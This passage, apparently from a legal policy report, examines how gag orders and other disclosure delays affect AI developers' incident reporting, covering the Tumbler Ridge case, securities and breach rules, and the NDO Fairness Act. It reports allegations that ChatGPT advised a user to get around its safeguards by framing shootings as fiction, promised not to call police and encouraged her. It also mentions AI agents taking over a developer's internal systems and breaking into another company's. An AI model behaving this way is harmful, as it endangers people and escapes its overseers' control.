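Notifying one trusted person at the developer would help. The host could ask the judge for permission to tell the developer's general counsel, much as a court let Google tell the *New York Times*'s in-house lawyer about a demand for reporters' email logs. Investigators may want to tell someone anyway, to stop the theft rather than let it continue for a year. But if the manager they suspect is the general counsel's boss, they will probably wait.

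### A state deadline that falls during a federal order

Suppose that in 2027 someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and it causes $2 billion in damage. On June 3 the developer confirms that its model carried out the attack. The developer has 72 hours to report it to New York and until June 18 to report it to California's emergency office. On June 4 the FBI serves a warrant for the user's chats, with a gag order that lasts until June 2028.

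The developer first has to work out whether a state office counts as "any other person". The text of subsection (b) has no exception for government agencies, although its heading, "notice to subject of governmental access", suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of the suspect. The Act also borrows its definitions from section 2510 of Title 18, which defines "person" to include any employee or agent of the United States or a state. An office can read a report only through its employees, so the developer should assume that it can't tell the office about the warrant.

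The developer can still file its incident report under a gag order, because California does not require the report to mention a government demand for records. The developer can write that its model carried out the attack at a user's direction and that the damage exceeded $1 billion. The gag order therefore does not excuse missing the deadline.

The developer does have to explain why the incident qualifies. If it knows the size of the damage only because an FBI agent mentioned it, including the figure could reveal its contact with the FBI. The developer could instead use the victims' public statements or make its own estimate. If it had neither, it could ask the prosecutor for permission to use the figure.

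A state official might then ask whether the FBI has been in touch. The developer can't confirm this and shouldn't falsely deny it. It can reply that it never discusses legal demands, but this works only if it gives the same reply when it hasn't received one. As soon as the gag order arrives, the developer would do better to ask the prosecutor for a change that lets it speak to the state office. The office's copy is exempt from California's public records law, which makes the request easier to grant. Even if a state law required the developer to disclose the demand itself, the federal order would prevail.

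The same solution should work for a report to the European Commission's AI Office. A US gag order doesn't suspend a reporting duty under European law, but the developer can meet that duty by reporting what the model did, without mentioning the warrant.

### Banning or warning a user under investigation

A developer that receives a warrant for a dangerous user's chats may want to ban him at once. A banned user will usually have no reason to suspect that the police are involved, because bans are common. Anthropic alone banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026.

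The man in the warehouse case could still become suspicious if the model has helped him for two weeks and the developer then bans him the day after the warrant. Investigators may prefer to leave the account open so that he doesn't switch to a competitor's chatbot, where they would have to start again. But section 2705(b) only lets a judge restrict what a provider tells people, and doesn't authorize an order to keep serving a customer. The developer shouldn't let its model keep helping with an arson merely because the police want more evidence.

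The developer could first fix the flaw for all users, so that the model refuses his questions without singling him out. It could then ban him under its ordinary rules and send the standard message. Before banning him, it should make sure it has saved the chats the police asked it to preserve.

Warning the user is riskier. The developer can send an automatic message saying that his questions break the rules on violence, if everyone who asks such questions gets it. But if the developer sends a personal message advising him to be careful about what he types, a judge could easily conclude that the developer was trying to notify him of a warrant, even if the message doesn't mention one. Prosecutors might call the message obstruction of justice.

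OpenAI's policy on government requests covers when the company tells users about a demand, but it has no rule on banning or warning a user who is under investigation. A written rule would help staff treat that user like any other. Equal treatment is also the developer's best defense if a prosecutor later claims that a ban tipped off the user.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. OpenAI later said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the families and others suing the company claim two employees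 who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her brother, five students and an education assistant, and then herself. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. The public learned about Van Rootselaar's banned ChatGPT account from the *Wall Street Journal* ten days after the attack. Minister Evan Solomon then called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).

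OpenAI's letter to Solomon shows what a developer can disclose during a police investigation. The company explained the ban and revealed that Van Rootselaar had later opened a second account. It also said that it had since tightened its rules and would now report the first account to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. All of this came from the company's own records and decisions.

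If a gag order had accompanied a demand for her chats that week, OpenAI could have sent nearly the same letter. Only its promise to cooperate with the police investigation would have been awkward, and only if the order covered the investigation as well as the demand. Even then, a judge would have had little reason to object, since the police had already confirmed it.

OpenAI did not disclose the chats. In September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced a lawsuit against the company and complained that it had refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner, who was investigating separately, ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents. The company asked a court to review that order in October (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order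 for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Some of the chats became public through the magazine *Mother Jones*, which had obtained them. It reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Other developers would have wanted to check their models for this weakness, but the report came seven months after the shooting and more than a year after OpenAI had banned the first account. OpenAI could have described the weakness earlier in general terms without publishing anything she wrote.

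By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in federal court in California from victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. The company asked the judge to dismiss them and to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the material. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives the company's three grounds for sealing and her answers. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) adds that the RCMP took no position.

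| OpenAI's ground for sealing | Why the judge rejected it |
|---|---|
| The RCMP was still investigating the shooting | The RCMP had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
| The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of users' communications | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI's reference to the law was vague, and nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month |

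None of these grounds was a gag order, which a government asks a judge to impose on a company. Here OpenAI asked for secrecy and the provincial government opposed it. OpenAI cited the police investigation, although the police had not asked the court to keep the chats secret.

A gag order would also have been a poor reason to seal the logs, because it would have barred disclosure of a demand for the chats, not of the chats themselves. Section 2705(b) doesn't cover Canadian orders, so it could have applied only if American prosecutors had collected the records on the RCMP's behalf.

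On the Act, the judge found only that OpenAI, which had to justify sealing, hadn't shown that it covers ChatGPT. She did not have to decide whether the Act can ever cover a chatbot. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, takes the ruling as a warning that a company's privacy arguments offer users little protection once a court is involved. That fairly describes this case, but another developer could bring better evidence about how it stores and processes chats.

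In arguing for sealing, OpenAI told a federal court that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The company would find it awkward to argue the opposite later if it wanted to escape a gag order.

Newly unredacted complaints became public on December 8, as the judge had ordered. They quote selected exchanges from the thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. Johnson (2026), in *Barbie with a body count*, reported that Van Rootselaar had asked the chatbot whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall. According to the complaints, it assured her that it would not call the police. When she told it about her access to firearms, it allegedly replied that she had "bridged fantasy and reality".

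These exchanges are much more informative than OpenAI's letter to Solomon, which described what the company had done about the account but not how the model had behaved. A reader of the letter might have thought the company's only mistake was not calling the police. The complaints suggest that the model also encouraged her, a behavior other developers can test for.

Corley allowed redactions of some names and of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file those conversations under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content, because the chatbot's answers to someone who had identified herself as a minor were a central issue in the lawsuits. A developer could edit an incident report similarly, describing how its model responded but leaving out instructions that would help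 another attacker.

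## Incident disclosures delayed without a nondisclosure order

No gag order required OpenAI to try to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. Without such an order, a developer may still keep quiet about an incident because an official asked it to, a statute lets officials postpone a notice, it agreed to wait while others fix a flaw, or it prefers not to publish. The silence looks the same to outsiders in each case, but the limits on it differ greatly.

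### Requests with no legal force

Investigators sometimes ask a company, without a court order, to keep a subpoena secret. The request may be one sentence in a cover letter warning that disclosure could impede the investigation. Since grand jury secrecy doesn't bind witnesses, a company that declines the request breaks no law unless it is trying to obstruct the investigation. A small company without a lawyer could think the request is legally binding. If the demand is an ordinary subpoena, the company should look for a separate order signed by a judge.

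In March 2017, US Customs and Border Protection sent Twitter a summons for records that would identify who ran an account critical of the government's immigration policy. The agency asked Twitter to keep the summons secret indefinitely but had no gag order. Twitter sued, which made the summons public, and the agency withdrew it the next day.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to notify users of government demands, so they shouldn't hide one from a user just because an official asks, though OpenAI might invoke its exception for "counterproductive" notice. SpaceXSI has made no such promise, so it could agree to any request for secrecy.

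Those promises concern users whose data a government wants. They don't commit a company to publish an incident report when an official asks it to wait. If the detective in the warehouse case had no gag order, he could still phone the developer and ask it not to warn anyone about the flaw until he had made an arrest. The developer could refuse, or it could agree and never mention the call.

A developer might have a good reason to agree to stay quiet, for example if an arrest was two days away. But it may also find it hard to refuse an agency that regulates it or buys its products. Under the Constitution, an official may try to persuade a developer to stay quiet but may not threaten it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices that listed objectionable titles, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend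 prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban a book. A developer that gives in to a threat is unlikely to tell anyone, so courts will rarely hear of such threats.

### Breach notices that police can postpone

California's breach-notification law, section 1798.82 of the state's Civil Code, requires a business to tell residents when someone has acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them. Since January 2026, the business has had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach. It can take longer if it needs time to work out the extent of the breach and secure its systems, or if the police need a delay.

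A law enforcement agency can postpone the notice if it "determines that the notification will impede a criminal investigation". No judge reviews the decision, and the law doesn't limit how long the notice can be postponed, so a detective can get an open-ended delay more easily than a prosecutor can get a gag order. The business must send the notice promptly once the agency decides that doing so will no longer compromise the investigation.

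However, the business must disclose in the notice whether a police investigation delayed it, if the business can determine this by the time it sends the notice. When a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who posts these notices online. The people affected learn about both the breach and the delay, whereas a user may never learn that the government demanded their records, even after the gag order on the company expires.

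The law covers few AI incidents. It would apply if a hacker copied users' email addresses and passwords from a developer, or their names along with medical details from their chats. It wouldn't apply if someone stole a model or used one to help commit arson. The delay also applies only to the notice the statute requires, so the developer could still publish an account of how the hacker got in.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

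Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required listed companies to tell investors about material cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company must file a report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but it can omit technical details that would hamper the company's response.

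The Attorney General can postpone the report by determining that disclosure "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notifying the SEC in writing. The delay comes in stages:

| Stage | Maximum length | What the Attorney General must find |
|---|---|---|
| First delay | 30 days | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second delay | 30 more days | The risk continues |
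| Final delay | 60 more days | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security |
| Anything longer | Set by the SEC | Further delay is necessary, and the SEC agrees to grant it |

The Department of Justice's (2023) guidelines for these decisions allow a delay only if disclosing the incident would be dangerous, however dangerous the incident itself is. The department expects that most companies can describe an incident safely in general terms. Its examples of exceptions are cases where the attackers used a flaw that has no fix yet, where publicity would expose sensitive government information, or where agents are about to arrest dangerous hackers or seize their servers. The department can also postpone only part of a report, so that a company discloses when an attack happened but not how.

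Asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline, according to guidance from SEC staff. The law firm Skadden (2023) adds that when a delay runs out, the company has four business days to file even if it has asked for more time. Hester Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who opposed the rule, called the exception overly narrow and predicted that getting approval within four days would be "quite a feat". SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, describes the process as much narrower than the law enforcement delays in most state breach laws.

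Government agencies can also start the process, but under the guidelines they are to find out whether the company would agree to wait. The Attorney General's decision allows a company to stay silent but doesn't require it to. A gag order requires silence about a government demand but doesn't postpone an incident report, so a publicly listed developer under one would still have to report a material theft on time.

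The Justice Department doesn't seem to have published a count of the delays it has granted. According to Ervine (2024) in *Cybersecurity*, Matthew Olsen, then the official responsible for these decisions, said the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions" in the rule's first six months. At least two companies have disclosed their own delays.

AT&T (2024) reported on July 12, 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its cellular customers, and that the department had approved delays in disclosing this on May 9 and June 5. The company had known since April, according to OPB's *AT&T says call and text data was stolen* (2024). The networking company F5 disclosed an intrusion in October 2025, about a month after the department approved a delay on September 12. The intruders had taken information about flaws F5 had not yet fixed in its products, a situation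 that resembles the first example in the guidelines.

Companies don't have to say in the report that the government delayed it. AT&T and F5 volunteered that, presumably to show that they weren't late. AT&T's disclosure let Senator Charles Grassley cite both of its delays when he wrote to the Justice Department about the breach.

These few cases may understate how much companies hold back, because a company that decides an incident isn't material can delay disclosing it without anyone's permission. The trade associations counted fewer than half as many Item 1.05 reports in 2025 as in the year before, while companies filed about 50 cyber reports under Item 8.01, a voluntary category with no deadline.

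The associations want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They argue that early publicity alerts attackers, and that extortionists threaten to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. Consumer Reports' *Opposition to repealing Item1.05* (2025) responded to an earlier petition and found the case for repeal unconvincing. Repeal would remove the deadline and the Attorney General's role, giving each company more control over when it discloses incidents, though general securities law would still require some disclosures.

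### When the securities rule would reach an AI developer

The rule applies to companies that must file reports under section 13 or 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming to sell shares to the public soon. The rule would apply to each company only after the SEC declared its registration statement effective, usually just before trading starts.

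Even then, the rule would cover only some AI incidents. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. The theft of a new model's weights would clearly fit, and investors would surely care about it. The warehouse plot wouldn't fit, because the man used his own account and didn't break into any of the developer's systems.

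The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents acted through OpenAI's systems, but the systems they broke into belonged to someone else. Their earlier takeover of OpenAI's internal software fits the definition better, because it put the company's own systems at risk. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it would then have had to decide, before anyone outside knew about the takeover, whether it was material.

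### An agreed delay over weaknesses in encryption

Security researchers often agree to keep a flaw secret until someone fixes it, but they usually set a deadline. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days.

A much larger delay of this kind became public on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and worked with it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses harmed nobody, so the discovery was not an incident, but developers could handle a dangerous flaw in a model in the same way.

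The argument for withholding the names is strong. The weaknesses are mathematical, so no software update can remove them, and the world has to move to different algorithms. An attacker with a capable model might need little more than a name to know where to look. The companies say the newer post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, so an organization can protect itself by switching without knowing exactly what is wrong with its old system.

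Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which names two targets: HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

Partial disclosure caused confusion and alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even experts unsure how serious the threat was. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up in replacing encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies issued their joint statement partly to calm people down.

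The companies have set no public date for naming the algorithms. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organizations will take longer. Because the companies also withheld the discovery dates, outsiders can't work out how long they and the government knew before the public did.

The government was outside the research and could test the companies' reasons, but it isn't neutral. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from a long delay. It publicly called for the old encryption to be replaced quickly, which suggests that it put protection first this time. It is also unclear how freely the companies agreed. Caputo and colleagues quote Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminding the companies of the accord they had signed at the White House in September. The companies haven't said whether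 they would have published more without the government's advice.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI did not alert the FBI and that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government.

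The public learned of the incident from the *New York Times* on July 4, 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. No agency could have asked for the delay, because nobody had told law enforcement.

OpenAI's reason was a fair one for not sending breach notices, which exist to protect people whose data has been stolen, but a weaker one for telling nobody. Other developers might have faced the same hacker, and governments had an interest in how well the company protected its technology. After the breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denied.

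The law has changed since then, but probably not enough to force OpenAI to disclose a similar intrusion publicly. SB 53 wouldn't apply, because the hacker never reached a model's weights. California's breach law still applies only if personal information is stolen. The EU's code might require a confidential report if regulators considered the breach serious. The securities rule could require a public one, but only if OpenAI had listed shares and judged the theft material.

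OpenAI's own practice has changed more. It kept the 2023 intrusion secret, but in August 2026 it published the critical report on the Hugging Face attack that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered. It was under more pressure in 2026 because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the 2023 hacker.

The company also still leaves incidents out of its public disclosures. It told California about far more losses of control than it had told the public. Gag orders under section 2705(b) could hardly explain the difference, because these events happened during the company's own tests and involved no customer's account.

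### Deadlines, outside checks and eventual disclosure

| Reason for silence | Is there a deadline? | Does an outsider check the reason? | Does the public learn of the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | No, but the company can speak at any time | No | Only if someone involved reveals it |
| California breach law | Not while police say notice would impede their investigation | No, the agency investigating the breach decides | Usually, because the notice must mention a police delay |
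| Securities rule | 60 days, or 120 for national security, unless the SEC allows more | Yes, the Justice Department, though it may also be investigating | Often, but the company need not mention it |
| Agreed delay | Only if the parties set one | Sometimes; the government took part in the cryptography case | Yes in the cryptography case, but not how long it lasted |
| Developer's choice | No, unless a reporting law applies | No | Only through a leak, an investigation or a later admission |

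None of these delays needs a judge's approval. A prosecutor who wants a gag order must at least persuade a judge that disclosure will do harm, and the company can challenge the order in court, but an executive who wants to keep an intrusion quiet usually has to persuade only colleagues. If the police also ask for silence, the company can later blame them for a delay it wanted anyway, and only a written record of the request would show who asked for what.

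## Proposals to limit secrecy and protect incident reporting

Two bills in Congress would limit how long government demands can be kept secret and require the government to tell people afterwards that it sought their records. The bills would change when a developer can mention a demand and how soon it learns that investigators have searched its files at a cloud host. Neither bill is about incident reporting, and most of the protection for it would have to come from developers, judges and state legislatures.

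### What the NDO Fairness Act would change

The NDO Fairness Act, named after nondisclosure orders, would rewrite section 2705(b). On August 31, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the version printed in the Congressional Record's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026).

| | Section 2705(b) now | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Whatever the court considers appropriate | Up to 90 days, or a year in child exploitation cases, with extensions of up to 90 days each |
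| What the judge must find | Reason to believe that notice will cause one of five harms | That one of the same harms is "likely", in written findings based on specific facts |
| Tailoring | No rule | The order must be narrow, and no less restrictive measure would do |
| What the judge must read | No rule | Each demand that the order covers |
| If the provider objects | No pause | The provider can hold back the records for 72 hours, unless the court changes that |
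| When the order expires | Nobody has to tell the user | The government must notify the user within five business days |
| Statistics | None | Annual totals from the Attorney General for each federal court district |

The word "likely" is not obviously much stricter than the present test, although *NDO Fairness Act*, from Senator Coons's office, describes the change as a higher standard of proof. Requiring judges to write down their reasons should matter more. The two lines of findings behind the order X received would not be enough. Prosecutors would also have to tell the judge whether the user already knows about the investigation and whether they suspect the user of the crime.

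The tailoring rule would write strict scrutiny into the statute, so courts would no longer have to decide whether the First Amendment requires it. It would also make judges consider letting the provider notify someone inside the customer's organization or the organization's lawyer. The Third and D.C. Circuits refused to assess whether such a person could be trusted.

The bill would end gag orders on future subpoenas, because a judge can't read a subpoena that prosecutors haven't written yet. The D.C. Circuit had left room for a limited version of these orders.

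The government's notice would have to include a copy of the demand and describe the investigation. The user would then have 180 days to request a copy of what the provider handed over. Since section 2705(b) applies to any governmental entity, these rules would bind state prosecutors, whom Justice Department policy doesn't cover.

The notice rule has gaps that matter for chatbots. It protects the "named customer or subscriber", but the 2025 warrant to OpenAI identified an account by its prompts because the agents had no name. The government could argue that it didn't owe that user notice. If investigators demanded a therapy app's data from an AI developer, the named customer would be the app company. The duty to notify also arises only when a gag order expires, so the government still wouldn't have to notify a user if it got a warrant without a gag order.

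The bill makes a further exception for child exploitation cases, in which the judge may presume that disclosure would do harm and skip the written findings. The warrant to OpenAI concerned sites for child sexual abuse material, so the bill would have done little to limit a gag order in the best-known chatbot case.

### How the Senate version differs

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026) in January. It has the same time limits, findings, notice and statistics. The important difference is that, in the Senate text, a provider's objection pauses its duty to hand over the records until the court decides the challenge, unless the government persuades the court to lift the pause sooner.

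The difference between the Senate and House texts could have mattered in Twitter's fight over the warrant for Donald Trump's account. Twitter challenged its gag order on February 2, 2023, and the judge ruled on March 3. Under the Senate text, Twitter could have withheld the records for those 29 days unless the judge lifted the pause. Under the House text, it could have withheld them for only three days unless the judge extended the pause, which a judge in a hurry might not do.

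The House bill originally had the longer pause too (Bill Sponsor, *NDO Fairness Act*, 2025), but the House shortened it before passage. The longer pause is better for users, but it would matter less to a developer that only wants to publish a report on its model.

The House passed its bill by voice vote. According to FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, the Senate received it on September 14 and referred it to the Judiciary Committee, which had taken no further recorded action by late October. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

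### Why it stalled before, and what Arctic Frost changed

The House has passed a version of this bill three times. The Lobby News' *NDO Fairness Act* records passage in June 2022, and ProPublica's *NDO Fairness Act* records 412 votes in favor in May 2023. Each time, the last recorded step was referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither source explains why the bill stalled there. A plausible reason is that it was a low priority, since few constituents know that a gag order has affected them.

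This time some senators had been affected themselves. Arctic Frost, the federal investigation into efforts to overturn the 2020 election, had produced the Twitter warrant. Its prosecutors also subpoenaed phone companies for lawmakers' toll records, which show the numbers a phone called and how long the calls lasted. Grassley, Johnson and Jordan (2025), three Republican committee chairmen, wrote to Chief Judge Boasberg about 45 of the investigation's subpoenas to Verizon and AT&T, all with gag orders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Demands Answers from Telecom Companies* later counted 84 subpoenas to three companies, ten of them for records of 20 current or former Republican members of Congress.

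The gag orders covering senators' records lasted a year, according to Fox News. Senator Hyde-Smith's office says the subpoena to Verizon was dated May 25, 2023, so that gag order expired around May 2024 unless a judge extended it. The senators found out in October 2025, through an investigation by Senator Charles Grassley's staff. The one-year limit did little to help them because nobody had a duty to tell them when it ended.

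The Senate first tried to protect only its own members, through a provision that became law in November 2025. It let senators sue for at least $500,000 in damages if nobody notified them of a demand for their data, as Lawfare's *The Law Allowing Senators to Sue Over Phone Searches* explains. The House voted 427–0 to repeal it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026), and the repeal later became law. In the August debate, Representative Jamie Raskin presented the NDO Fairness Act as a way to protect everyone else too.

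The affair has improved the bill's chances. The bill is also now before the committee that Grassley chairs. But the senators object partly to who was investigated, and a senator angry at one prosecutor may not want to restrict every police department.

### What prosecutors and police object to

Police organizations argue that the bill would add work at the start of an investigation, when suspects can delete accounts or move to encrypted services within hours. They worry most about cases of child abduction, drug networks and online predators, where one warning could alert a whole group.

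The objection about speed is weaker than it sounds, because prosecutors already have to ask a judge for a gag order and can have a provider preserve a user's records the same day. The burden of repeated applications is a better objection. A one-year gag order now takes one application, but under the bill it would take an initial order and four extensions, each with written findings. The gag order on Google in Jason Foster's case, which lasted more than five years, would have needed at least twenty extensions. In a long investigation of a large network, that is a lot of work for prosecutors and judges, but it would also discourage them from extending orders without thought.

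A further objection is that secrecy may be needed even when the person whose records are sought isn't a suspect. Dan Schwager, a former corruption prosecutor, defended the orders in Arctic Frost before a Senate subcommittee. In *Statement of Dan Schwager* (2026), he explained that prosecutors fear news of the subpoena will reach the target, even if they don't necessarily expect the phone's owner to destroy evidence. Jack Smith, the special counsel who ran the investigation, gave a similar reason in September 2026, saying that Trump had a history of threatening witnesses, according to Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026).

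The bill partly addresses this problem by allowing a judge to let the provider tell a particular person, who would then have to keep the demand secret too. This could work for a company's general counsel, but twenty members of Congress seem less likely to keep such a secret.

Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition of technology companies, supports the bill, and so does RAINN, an organization against sexual violence. RAINN's support is some evidence that some victims' advocates don't share the police view, at least given the bill's exception for child exploitation cases.

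### The bill on unsealing court files

The Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026 would open the court's own files to the public. Senators Ron Wyden, Steve Daines, Cory Booker and Lee reintroduced it in February, and Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed it as being in the Senate Judiciary Committee in early September.

According to a section-by-section summary from Senator Wyden's office (2026), courts could seal a surveillance order and its application for up to 180 days at a time. At first, the judge would generally have to grant the seal if the government certified that there was reason to believe publication would cause harm. To renew a seal after a year, the government would have to prove the danger with specific facts. Anyone could challenge a seal, and the government would pay a successful challenger's costs.

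Even while a file was sealed, the court would have to publish basic facts about it: the date, the type of order, the type of crime, the agency, and whether the government had asked to delay notice. In the warehouse case, the public entry might show that local police had obtained stored communications in an arson investigation. The required facts don't include the provider's name, so readers couldn't tell that the records came from a chatbot. But in a small town with only one likely suspect, that entry might be enough to alert him.

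This bill would fix some of the gaps in the other one. It would require the government to notify the people whose communications it obtained. Those people would probably include the therapy app's users and a suspect whom investigators at first knew only by his prompts. The bill would also require notice within five days of an emergency disclosure, unless a court allowed a delay.

The bill covers applications for gag orders, so it might have helped Foster's group find out why a court had imposed one on Google. It is less clear how the bill would interact with grand jury secrecy under Rule 6(e). Courts would have two years to set up the new system, and state courts could take longer.

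### The warehouse warrant under the NDO Fairness Act

Suppose the House bill had been law when the judge signed the warehouse warrant on March 4, 2026.

| Date | If prosecutors let the order expire | If they keep extending it |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 2026 | The judge writes findings and silences the developer for 90 days. | The same |
| June 2, 2026 | The order expires, and the developer may tell the man. | The judge makes new findings and grants 90 more days. |
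| June 9, 2026 | The government must have notified him by now. | He still doesn't know. |
| August 31, 2026 | He has known for almost three months. | The first extension ends, and prosecutors need a second. |
| March 4, 2027 | Under present law, the original gag order would end today. | The order is still in force only if a judge has granted four extensions. |

The man would learn of the warrant about nine months earlier if prosecutors didn't ask for an extension, and the government would have to tell him about it regardless of what the developer did. *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026), from the congressman's office, overstates the bill's effect by promising that people will learn of a search within 90 days, since the bill doesn't limit the number of extensions.

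If the police arrested him in April, the need for secrecy would probably change. Prosecutors would have 14 days to tell the court, and the court could then end the order early. The bill is badly drafted here, because it requires notice when an order expires but doesn't mention orders that a judge cancels.

The report on the model's flaw would change much less. The developer could describe the flaw in March under either law, because both cover only the existence of the demand. From June, it could add that a warrant had led its staff to the chats. The tailoring rule would give the developer a stronger argument for removing the words "the investigation" from an order.

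The bill would help most when a model's weights are stolen and investigators serve a secret warrant on the developer's cloud host. The judge would have to consider whether the host could safely tell the developer's general counsel. If that was too risky, the first order would last 90 days instead of a year, and the government would then have to notify the developer. That is still a long time to leave a suspected thief active, but the developer could change its passwords and start reporting the theft much sooner than under a one-year order.

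### Publishing counts of gag orders

Both bills would have the government publish totals of gag orders. The NDO Fairness Act's figures would be reported by court district, so they wouldn't show how many orders OpenAI or Anthropic received, but developers could publish those numbers themselves. EFF has asked chatbot companies for totals of government demands, and Microsoft and Meta have at times released figures on gag orders. Asking AI developers for both kinds of figures would therefore go only slightly beyond existing practice.

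A useful report would give the number of orders received, expired and extended, and the number of users told afterwards. Official figures would also help. Fitzgerald told the House that nearly all of more than 24,000 subpoenas to Google in the second half of 2024 came with secrecy orders, a much higher share than the 67% that Meta reported for 2019. Without a public count, nobody can easily check whether Google's share is typical.

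If a small developer objects that a very low count might alert a suspect, it could publish a range or wait a year. The stronger objection is that the count would reveal nothing about incidents. An order covering chats that merely support an alibi would be counted the same way as one covering the arson plot. Developers could therefore also publish the number of their incident reports that omit facts because of a gag order. No one seems to publish that number, and it would be the first direct evidence of how often these orders affect incident reporting. A developer with only one such report would need to wait or use a range, since readers might guess which report it was.

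### Marking what is missing and adding it later

A developer could state in an incident report that the law prevents it from including some facts. Nobody seems to have proposed this for gag orders on AI developers, but other disclosure rules work similarly. California's breach law requires a business to state whether police delayed its notice. Under the securities rule on cyber incidents, a company that lacks a required fact when it files must say so and amend its report once it has the fact.

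But the statement itself can be a clue. If only the report on the warehouse plot has a line about legal restrictions, the man may guess that there is a warrant. A developer can avoid this by printing the same line in every report about a user. The line would always be true, because section 2702 restricts what a provider can reveal of a user's chats even without a gag order. Readers would learn very little about any one case from it, but it is probably the best a developer can do in a public report while an order lasts.

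This makes a later supplement more important. When the order ends, the developer could add what it left out, such as the fact that investigators found petrol and a copied key. Other developers would then know that the model's advice had come close to causing a fire. The practice would extend OpenAI's promise to notify users after a gag order expires. OpenAI also updated its public account of the Hugging Face attack as it learned more. A developer could commit to publishing the supplement by a deadline, such as 30 days after the order expires, and keep a dated list of the facts it withheld.

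Privacy is the best argument against doing this routinely. The police may have cleared the man, and grand jury secrecy exists partly to protect people in his position. A supplement could let neighbors or colleagues recognize him as a former suspect. The developer should therefore notify him first and add only facts that help explain how dangerous the model's behavior was. Disclosing only the warrant would harm him without helping anyone fix a model.

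### Asking the judge for a safety exception

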